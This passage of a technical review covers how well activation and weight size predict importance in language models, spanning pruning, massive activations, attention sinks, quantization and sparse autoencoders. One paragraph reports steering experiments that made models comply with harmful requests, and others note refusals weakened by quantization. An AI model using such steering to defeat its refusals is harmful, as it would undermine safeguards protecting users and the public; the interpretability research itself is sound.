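This is good evidence that activation size is a useful guide. At 40% sparsity, Llama-3-8B's average score on six tasks fell only from 68.1 to 66.2, and text generation ran up to 1.53 times as fast among the models Liu and colleagues timed. The score dropped to 63.4 at 50% sparsity and 52.6 at 65%. Llama-2-70B lost only about three points at 65%.

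The distribution of the activations helps explain both the success and the decline. Liu and colleagues found that activations cluster around zero and roughly follow either a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The smallest 50% of values account for only about 7% of the sum of squares in a Gaussian distribution and about 3% in a Laplace distribution. For the smallest 65%, the shares rise to about 17% and 9%. If all columns of W were perpendicular and had the same norm, these shares would equal the relative squared error in the layer's output from pruning those activations.

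Liu and colleagues note that a small activation could still have a large effect if its column of W has a large norm, but they found that ranking by size worked well in practice. Besides size, TEAL uses measured error to set how many entries to remove at each matrix. The error is measured over a block, the group of matrices that make up one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. When measuring perplexity, the researchers also left the first half of each passage untouched, because thresholding does much more damage to the first few tokens, which receive an unusually large share of the attention.

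*WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each activation's absolute value by the norm of the corresponding weight column and keeps the entries with the highest products. When the columns are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squared products of the removed entries, so this choice gives the smallest possible error for that layer. Chen and colleagues rotate the model beforehand to make the columns perpendicular, without changing what the full model computes. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product to find neurons that refusals depend on.

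The rotation could itself improve the results, so they also tested TEAL on the rotated model. The full Llama-3-8B model scores an average of 72.99 on eight commonsense tasks.

| Sparsity | TEAL | TEAL after rotation | WINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.82 | 72.91 | 73.09 |
| 40% | 71.60 | 72.05 | 72.43 |
| 50% | 70.03 | 70.36 | 71.05 |
| 65% | 62.02 | 63.52 | 65.63 |

At 65% sparsity, WINA gains 3.6 points over TEAL. The rotation accounts for 1.5 of those points and the weight norms for 2.1. On Llama-2-7B, the weight norms also add 2.1 points at 65% sparsity, but they make no useful difference at 25% and 40%. Activation size therefore provides most of the information needed for pruning at moderate sparsity, and sensitivity starts to matter when the method has to choose among larger activations.

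WINA does not always outperform TEAL. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) compared the two methods' perplexity on general web text. On Llama-2-7B at 70% sparsity, WINA did better, with 10.72 against TEAL's 15.85. On Llama-3-8B, WINA did worse, with 27.78 against 24.09, although its average accuracy on the tasks was still higher. TEAL's fixed threshold can remove fewer entries than intended, as it did on Llama-2-7B, which gives TEAL a slight advantage in such comparisons.

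Agarwalla and Lin also removed activations from one block at a time and found that early blocks were much more sensitive than later ones. Their method removes fewer activations from sensitive blocks and lets the number vary slightly between tokens. It lowered the perplexity of Llama-3-8B at 70% sparsity to 21.55. Measuring each block's sensitivity therefore improved on a score that already combined activation size with weight norms.

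The sparsity at which quality declines sharply also depends on the task. When Chen and colleagues used TEAL to remove half the activations of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, its average score on commonsense questions fell by 1.7 points, its score on grade-school mathematics by 4.1 and its score on writing code by 9.2. With WINA, the commonsense average fell by 0.9 points and the mathematics score by 2.7, while the code score rose slightly. An engineer who tested only commonsense questions could miss the damage TEAL does to coding ability.

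How well small activations indicate unimportance depends partly on training, which can change how many activations a model can lose before its accuracy drops sharply. In *SGA-Sparse* (2026), every method without training lost more than 10 points of average accuracy when it removed 75% of the feed-forward activations. Models trained on 30 billion tokens with sparse activations lost only 0.2 to 1.7 points at 75% and 0.8 to 2.7 points at 85%. Training also makes a difference in ordinary models. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger instruction-tuned models tolerate more sparsity than their pretrained versions.

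### Small singular values

A weight matrix can also be pruned by direction. Singular value decomposition expresses any matrix W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term multiplies the input's component along the direction vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. Dropping the terms with the smallest singular values changes the matrix as little as possible for the number of terms dropped, but it ignores how large the inputs are along each vᵢ.

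In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that dropping small singular values can improve a model. Their method, LASER, keeps only the largest singular values of one matrix in one layer, sometimes less than a tenth of them. They used 20% of each dataset to search for the best matrix, layer and number of singular values to keep, then tested that choice on the rest.

The language model GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gain for Llama 2 7B was much smaller, from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J did not improve on another dataset, HotPotQA. Most of the benefits came from applying the operation to feed-forward matrices in late layers, while applying it to early layers made performance worse. GPT-J also became slightly worse at predicting general text, with perplexity rising from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on which matrix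 was changed.

Sharma and colleagues then ran the model with only the small terms of the matrix, on questions it had answered correctly only after LASER was applied. It often output a wrong name of the right kind, or a common word such as "the". They suggest that the small terms produce answers that conflict with those from the large terms, so removing the small terms allows the model to give the correct answer. LASER helped most with facts that were rare in the training data.

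The small singular values did matter. Removing them changed the answers to many questions, so they had a large causal effect, although it was harmful on that task.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M by size into ten equal groups. They then removed one group at a time from every matrix of the same type, across all layers, and measured perplexity. Removing the largest tenth always did the most damage. In the matrices that compute attention queries, keys and values, removing smaller singular values did less damage, as a ranking by size predicts. In the feed-forward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing several of the middle groups.

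They also compared the singular values with those expected from a random matrix. Pythia's feed-forward matrices had values both above and below the random range. The input directions for these values overlapped strongly with principal components of the activations, while directions for values within the range did not. For values below the range, the overlap appeared late in training. This suggests that training aligned these directions with the data, although overlap alone doesn't establish that they affect the output.

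Staats and colleagues also tested BERT, an older language model, on a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning the model on the questions, its accuracy was about the same as with no removal, but the same removal after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply. They argue that this explains the conflict with LASER, since small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning and Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning.

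This explanation is incomplete. The remaining weights can compensate during fine-tuning after the removal, so the experiment doesn't show that the small values were unimportant beforehand. The Pythia results also show that small values can matter in a model without any fine-tuning. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the two groups changed and measured. LASER changes one carefully chosen matrix and tests whether answers improve on one task, while Staats and colleagues change all the matrices of one type and measure general prediction. Both found that removing small singular values makes general prediction somewhat worse.

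### When weight size tracks importance

Pruning experiments test a rule by measuring how well the pruned model performs. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, instead compared weight size with a causal score for each neuron, the Shapley value from game theory. They trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons, to recognize handwritten digits. To calculate the score, they switched neurons off in many combinations and averaged how much accuracy each neuron added to the neurons still working. This captures cases in which two neurons can replace each other, which deleting one neuron at a time would miss.

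In networks trained without a penalty on large weights, the correlation between a neuron's Shapley value and the average absolute value of its incoming and outgoing weights was close to zero for networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the minimum for the task. The correlation was higher in larger networks. With a penalty on the weights, especially one on their absolute values (L1 regularization), it was high at every network size.

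A likely reason is that a minimal network needs nearly all its neurons, so their importance varies little, leaving little variation for weight size to predict. Larger networks have more neurons than they need, and a penalty shrinks the weights of those that contribute little. In networks of 200 neurons with a penalty, removing the 160 least important neurons left accuracy unchanged, while removing the 40 most important reduced it to chance. Without a penalty, removing the 40 most important left accuracy at 50%.

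The perplexities under magnitude pruning show that weight size often does not work well for language models, although we might expect it to work for them too because they are large and usually train with weight decay. Dixit and colleagues averaged over all the weights of a neuron, and their networks' input pixels share a common scale. In a language model, magnitude pruning compares individual weights, and some inputs are far larger than others. Wanda improves greatly on magnitude pruning by adding the input norm, which suggests that these differences in input scale cause much of the failure.

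## Extremely large activations and quantization

The largest inputs to a language model's layers take two forms. An outlier channel is a coordinate of the activation vector that has very large values on many tokens. A massive activation is a single value that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest and occurs at one of a few fixed coordinates, on one of a few tokens. Both make it harder to quantize a model, that is, to store its numbers with fewer bits. They also let researchers test directly whether the largest activations in a network have the largest effects.

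### Outlier channels and super weights

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that switching off a few output dimensions badly disrupted each of six BERT models, although this changed less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters. Four other transformers, including GPT-2, also had such dimensions, but the severity of the disruption varied. The researchers pointed to LayerNorm, which had both a large multiplier and a large offset in these dimensions throughout the model, and didn't attribute the disruption to magnitude alone.

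In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for outlier channels in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a channel if its values reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens. In large models, each channel had outliers either in most layers or in none. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, although they made up about 0.1% of all channels. Setting the same number of random channels to zero raised it by about 0.1%.

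A single weight can be just as critical. Yu and colleagues described such "super weights" in 2024 and linked them to very large activations. However, size alone doesn't reliably identify them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that the OLMo models depend on their super weights, but found that zeroing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm. The largest weights in that Qwen model are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, reaching 1.20 compared with 0.83.

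### Setting massive activations to zero or to their average

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a middle layer qualify. The largest is 2,622, and the median is 0.2. The massive activations always occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or newline. Sun and colleagues also found outlier channels in this model and in LLaMA2-13B, but none shared a coordinate with a massive activation.

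To test what these values do, they changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tasks:

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
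| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The averages came from a different collection of texts, so they held no information about the test passages. The large values in these places therefore hardly need to depend on the input. They work as biases, constants that the rest of the computation relies on. Their size correctly indicates that they are essential, but it would mislead someone looking for what the model has represented about a text.

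Variance is also a misleading guide to what matters. Over 100 passages, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, which is small relative to the average but 470 times the standard deviation of a median-sized activation (0.3). Replacing the largest activation with its average removed this variation and left perplexity unchanged. Normalization is a likely reason, because the massive values on a token keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, and RMSNorm removes any change in their common scale. If an analysis pools all tokens, the gap between the few tokens with massive values and the rest can also dominate the first principal component and distort the scores of sparse autoencoders.

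Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
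| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing the extremely large activations with their averages worked in all six models, while setting them to zero ruined only some. Size doesn't explain the difference. The largest activations in the Gemma 3 models exceed the usual 16-bit number format's limit of about 65,500, yet zeroing them barely affects Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail.

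### Comparisons with random activations

Several studies compare zeroing the largest activations with zeroing the same number of others. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the top four activations in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. Its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, whereas zeroing four random activations left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the top six lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones lowered it to 40.6%. In a small vision transformer, zeroing the top four lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%.

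These experiments zero equal numbers of activations but don't match the size of the change. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing the largest activation moves the vector about 13,000 times as far as zeroing one of median size. The comparison therefore shows that the model relies heavily on its largest values, but not that the output is more sensitive to them per unit of change. Fahradyan and colleagues tested only zeroing, so their results can't show whether a large activation acts as a constant or carries information.

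They did find a possible use for the constant. When they made small adversarial changes to the inputs, 59.4% of the GPT model's predictions stayed the same, but only 2.0% did after they set the top four activations to zero. They argue that a massive activation pushes a token's vector away from the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off, so small changes to the input cross fewer of them. Their proof covers networks of ReLU neurons and assumes that the large value dominates the vector and that the weights don't cancel it.

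*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use ordinary attention in only some layers and linear attention, which needs less computation, in the rest. The largest values in these models peak just before each ordinary attention layer. Zeroing four coordinates of the first token at each peak lowered average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4% across six models. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but accuracy on one test of finding a detail in a long text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. Accuracy still fell substantially when Su and colleagues held the divisor in RMSNorm fixed, so these values do more than set the scale of the other coordinates.

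### How massive activations produce attention sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form and attract attention, mainly in the Llama and Qwen models. The process starts with tokens that attend mostly to themselves. In a language model, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. An attention layer therefore applies a fixed linear map to this token, and the early layers push its vector towards one direction, s. Which token comes first hardly matters, since 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce massive activations in that position. Periods and newlines also attend strongly to themselves in the early layers, with a similar result.

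One or two early feed-forward layers then amplify vectors that point along s. These layers multiply two linear functions of their input, after passing one of them through a smooth gate. For these particular tokens the gate changes almost nothing, so the output is close to a plain product. At the few coordinates that become massive, it is approximately

λ(s·h)²,

where h is the normalized input and λ is a very large constant for that coordinate. The square makes the amplification selective. If one token's component along s is ten times another's, its output is a hundred times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which is why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. The constant λ is large because the matrix that writes the layer's output contains unusually large weights, as Yu and colleagues had also observed.

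The large values stay nearly constant in the residual stream because later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. One or a few layers near the end then cancel the large values by adding roughly the opposite amounts.

LLaMA2-7B normalizes the residual stream before each attention layer. The stream has 4,096 coordinates per token, and the two largest activations average 2,557 and −1,507. Leaving out the learned multipliers, RMSNorm scales these two values to about 55 and −33, and an ordinary value of 0.2 on the same token to about 0.004. Almost everything specific to the token disappears from the attention layer's input, so that input is nearly the same for all tokens with massive activations.

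A token with a massive activation therefore has nearly the same key in every text. In many heads, the queries of other tokens have a much larger dot product with this key than with ordinary keys. Attention weights come from a softmax of these dot products, so most of the attention goes to the token with the massive activation, which is called an attention sink.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar sequence in Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear in a single layer and sinks begin in the next. They also weakened the constant, instead of removing it, by masking some of the coordinates with large RMSNorm multipliers before attention. This raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.8% to 54.3%. This small gain shows that the model doesn't need the constant at full strength.

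### Large attention weights on small values

An attention sink can have enormous activations in the residual stream and still add little to an attention head's output. The head multiplies each token's attention weight by its value vector, which holds what the head copies from that token, and adds up the results. Suppose a sink receives 90% of the attention and its value vector has norm 0.1, while the ordinary tokens split the other 10% and all have the same value vector, with norm 1. The sink's contribution then has norm 0.09 and the ordinary tokens' combined contribution has norm 0.10, so the sink adds slightly less to the output despite receiving nine times as much attention.

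*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that a sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times smaller than others in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that in several vision-language models, the sinks inside images received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output norm. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction.

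Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that attending to tokens with small value vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested this account by setting the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention. Performance stayed about the same or improved slightly. An attention map is thus a poor guide to where a head's information comes from. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how much content it supplies.

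*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Small value vectors can also matter. When a head attends weakly to many tokens whose values point in a similar direction, their contributions add up. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that the sink's value points partly the opposite way and cancels some of this sum. Setting the sink's value to zero changed the output direction of heads with small outputs. This is consistent with the unchanged performance in the other experiment, because a shift in a small output may have no measurable effect on the model's answers.

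### Whether models need massive activations

Zeroing experiments show that many trained models depend on their massive activations. They can't show whether a model has to develop them in the first place. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are:

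| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function applied to each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate that depends on the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions with long contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

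The largest activation varies by a factor of about 250, while perplexity stays between 9.8 and 10.4. With the extra normalization or the bounded function, the largest activation is far smaller, but sinks stay common. Training only on long contexts produces enormous activations with few sinks. A trained model's dependence on a large constant therefore partly results from its design. Sun, Chen and colleagues found something similar when they gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value. The model performed as well as before and developed no massive activations.

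In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) argues that massive activations are hard to remove by changing the architecture. Vemula tested whether they arise because the residual stream has to serve both as a workspace and as the place where the model builds its answer. The experiment split the residual stream into two streams. Layers could write to and erase from the first but only add to the second, and the model computed its output from the second alone.

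The output stream still developed a large coordinate. In a model with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate's average size was 7.0 times that of the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. But it was more concentrated on the first token, where it was 3.4 times its average size over all tokens, compared with 1.0 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on writing to the output stream raised that ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the structure has a function, even though it can shrink without harming the model.

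The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears. The same coordinate was the largest in both streams, and the output stream received its content from the workspace through a map that initially copied everything unchanged, so the large value may have been copied too. The workspace also kept ordinary attention and RMSNorm, which are central to the process that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe. The result is evidence against the idea that a separate output channel is enough to remove massive activations, but only in models with up to 290 million parameters and with one training run per design.

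### Large coordinates as markers of subject matter

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that large coordinates are functional units that specialize in particular subjects. This conflicts with the view that large activations are mostly constants, whose size should reveal little about what a model is processing. The researchers set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured accuracy on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Removing the most important coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2b-it and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8b.

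They then tried to find the important coordinates from size alone. For each subject, they averaged each coordinate over the tokens of a question, took the absolute value, averaged again over layers and questions, and kept the 100 highest. This list contained 89% of the ten coordinates that mattered most in the zeroing test. A random list of 100 would contain about 4% of them, since Gemma-2-2b-it has 2,304 coordinates. Size was therefore a very good way to narrow the search, but the largest coordinate was not always the most important. Removing the largest lowered the score by an average of 11.4 points, compared with 14.6 points for removing the most important.

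Some of the selected coordinates did respond to content. Coordinate 2106 was large on biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and coordinate 1046 was large on numbers and mathematical symbols. Coordinate 334 ranked first in both biology and mathematics and was large on words related to the topic. On one biology question it reached 2,048 on the marker that opens the text, but only 130 to 147 on words such as "biology" and "respiration". A single coordinate can therefore hold a huge constant on one token and smaller, informative values on others. Zeroing the coordinate removes both, and Roh and colleagues did not test replacing it with its average. Owen and colleagues tested both methods on the massive activations of Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing them raised perplexity from 8.05 to 101.73, while replacing them with their averages left it at 8.05.

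Steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, gives better evidence that the informative part matters. In one experiment, Roh and colleagues used the difference between the average activations on questions the model had answered correctly and those on questions it had answered incorrectly. Adding this vector only at the selected coordinates raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 points when they added it at all coordinates. The restricted version did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18. However, each subject had only 50 test questions, so the average difference between the two methods is less than one question per subject. The scores are also the best each method achieved over all the settings tried.

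The second experiment used steering to make the model comply with harmful requests. Changing only the largest 13% of coordinates succeeded on 92% of requests, compared with 84% for all coordinates and less than 60% for the same number of random ones. Large coordinates may have done better than random ones partly because the steering vector's entries are probably larger there, which makes the total push stronger. But Roh and colleagues also tried stronger pushes along the random coordinates and did not match the result, so strength is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

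### Rounding with one shared scale

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a limited set of levels, usually evenly spaced. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, separated by 15 steps. Suppose one channel ranges from 0 to 64 and another from 0 to 2. If they share a scale, the larger channel's range makes each step 64/15, or about 4.3, and every value in the smaller channel rounds to 0. If the smaller channel has its own scale, each step is 2/15, or about 0.13, and the channel keeps most of its detail.

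Using more bits helps when the range is 64, because a shared 8-bit scale then has steps of 0.25, which leaves about eight steps for the smaller channel. But it doesn't help enough with massive activations. If we stored LLaMA2-7B's residual stream with 8 bits and one scale running from −2,622 to 2,622, the steps would be about 20.6, and every value between about −10.3 and 10.3 would round to 0. Only about 100 of the roughly 40,000 activations in the example from Sun, Chen and colleagues fall outside that range.

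*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activation in each of 24 recent models. It ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. In two pairs of models with similar total numbers of parameters, it was 14 and 23 times lower in the model that sends each token through only some of its weights. When activations were rounded to 8 bits with a single scale, their relative error tended to be larger in models with larger maxima. A large maximum is therefore a good warning of rounding error, although the rest of the distribution also affects the error. These results don't show whether the large values themselves matter.

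### What quantization methods do with outliers

LLM.int8() keeps the outliers at higher precision. It multiplies the input channels that contain values of 6 or more by their corresponding weights in 16 bits, multiplies the other channels in 8 bits, and adds the two results. More than 99.9% of the values still use 8 bits. In the rounding example, the small channel then gets its own scale.

The method's success doesn't by itself show that the large values are important, because removing them from the shared scale also preserves the precision of the other values. The zeroing experiment in the same paper is better evidence, since it showed that the model relies on these channels. But it doesn't show whether the model relies on how the values in these channels vary or only on their average.

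SmoothQuant keeps all the numbers at low precision but moves some of the activations' size into the weights. It divides each activation channel by a constant and multiplies the weights that read it by the same constant, so the layer's output stays the same. In its usual form, the constant is the square root of the channel's largest activation divided by the largest weight that reads it. Suppose the two channels in the example have largest weights of 0.25 and 0.5:

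| | Largest activation before | Largest weight before | Constant | Largest activation after | Largest weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel | 64 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Second channel | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first channel is now 4 times as large as the second, instead of 32 times. A shared 4-bit scale has steps of about 0.27, so the second channel keeps almost four steps. But the weights now differ more in size and are harder to round. SmoothQuant can build the division into the multipliers of the preceding normalization layer, so it adds no work when the model runs.

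As with any such rescaling, removing the first channel would have exactly the same effect on the output as before, even though its activations are now 16 times smaller.

Rotation methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant spread an outlier over many coordinates. They multiply the activations by a rotation matrix and the weights by its inverse, which again leaves the output unchanged before rounding. For example, one rotation turns the activation (64, 2, 0, 2) into (34, 30, 32, 32). The norm is the same, but the largest coordinate is about half as large, so a 4-bit scale from 0 to 34 has steps of about 2.3 instead of 4.3. The benefit grows with the number of coordinates. An outlier of 64 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates adds only 1 or −1 to each.

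This shows that a model doesn't need any single coordinate to be large. It doesn't show that large directions are unimportant, because a rotation changes the ranking of coordinates by size but not the order of the principal components.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) rounds only the weights but uses activation size to decide which weights most need protection from rounding error. Rounding a weight changes the layer's output by the rounding error times the weight's input. If the allowed weight values are 0.1 apart, the rounding error is at most 0.05. This changes the output by up to 0.05 when the input is 1 and by up to 0.5 when the input is 10. AWQ multiplies the weights on large inputs by a constant before rounding them and divides the inputs by the same constant. Doubling the weight and halving the input of 10 reduces the largest possible change from 0.5 to 0.25, as long as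 the doubled weight doesn't force the allowed values further apart.

AWQ also tested keeping 1% of the weights at full precision. Choosing the weights with the largest input activations recovered most of the lost quality, but choosing the largest weights worked little better than choosing at random. The paper measured quality mainly by averages such as perplexity, which can miss narrower losses, such as a model no longer refusing some requests after its stored keys and values are quantized.

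Input size works well here, as it did for pruning in Wanda, because it measures how much a change in a weight affects the layer's output. AWQ doesn't depend on large activations carrying more information than small ones. A large constant input would justify protecting its weights as much as one that varied with the text.

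## Similarity scores and sparse autoencoders

A few very large coordinates can distort a measurement much as they distort a shared rounding scale. Any score that sums squares or products of activations depends mostly on the largest ones, whether or not the model's output does. Such scores include cosine similarity and the squared error that researchers use to train and grade sparse autoencoders.

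### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers use it to judge whether a model represents two words similarly. Since the dot product is a sum over coordinates, we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the similarity.

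In the toy network with three coordinates, the first two tokens had the activations (12, 3, 4) and (12, −3, −4). Their cosine similarity is (144 − 9 − 16)/169, or 0.70. The first coordinate, which is the same on every token, contributes 0.85, and the other two together contribute −0.15. If we first subtract the average activation, (12, 0, 0), the similarity becomes −1.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the score in this way for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 coordinates per token. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

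A large constant could raise every similarity without changing which pairs are most alike. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and calculated how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the new similarities explained 3% of the variance in XLNet's last layer and 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. In late layers, a few coordinates largely determined which tokens counted as similar. Removing coordinates had much less effect in the early layers.

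They then set each coordinate to zero, one at a time, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the similarity score barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and the dominant coordinates often still mattered more than ordinary ones. The experiment covered only the last four layers of each model, where few later layers remain that could depend on a large constant. Its results therefore don't conflict with the finding that zeroing massive activations where they first appear causes severe damage.

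Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred correction is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought similarity scores closer to human ratings of word pairs in every layer except the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed to represent meaning poorly, now did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates also vary a great deal there. But standardizing gives all coordinates the same variance, so it can still exaggerate a coordinate that later layers ignore.

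### Squared error as a training objective

To rebuild an activation x, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a coefficient zⱼ, which is zero or positive, for each feature direction dⱼ. The decoder then adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where b is a learned constant. There are usually several times as many features as coordinates, but only a few have nonzero coefficients on any one token. Standard training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and keeps the number of active features low, either with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). This objective takes no account of the model's output.

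In the earlier example, two activations had variances of 100 and 0.01, and the smaller one accounted for 96% of the output variance. If a sparse autoencoder leaves out the smaller activation, its average squared error rises by 0.01. The error rises by the same amount if the autoencoder reconstructs the larger activation with a typical error of 0.1, or 1% of its standard deviation. Training therefore rewards removing that 1% error as much as representing the smaller activation.

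In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that an SAE may waste much of its limited capacity in this way. Larger SAEs often split one feature into several more specific ones, which lowers the squared error even if the distinctions don't affect the output. Braun and colleagues also found that a standard SAE faithfully reproduced a direction that had little effect on the output.

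Explaining variance doesn't guarantee finding the right features either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, the SAEs explained up to 71% of the variance and matched 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. We would expect this bias because frequent directions contribute more to the squared error. But the result depends on the type of SAE, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally frequent.

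### Error hidden by one direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these layers because of massive activations, which act mostly as constants and attract attention to a few tokens. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained variance splits exactly into two parts:

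total error = w₁ × (error along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (error outside PC1).

Each error is a fraction of the variance in its own part of the space. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the error outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the total error.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%, which leaves 0.112% of the variance outside PC1. The SAE misses 33.0% of that remainder, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance, so a researcher would report that the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. The formula predicts that the error outside PC1 is about 893 times the total error, and the measured ratio is 891.5.

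The high score is accurate for PC1, which many models depend on. But recording the component along PC1 takes only one number per token, and researchers train SAEs to find out what else the activation contains.

### Important features that do not recur

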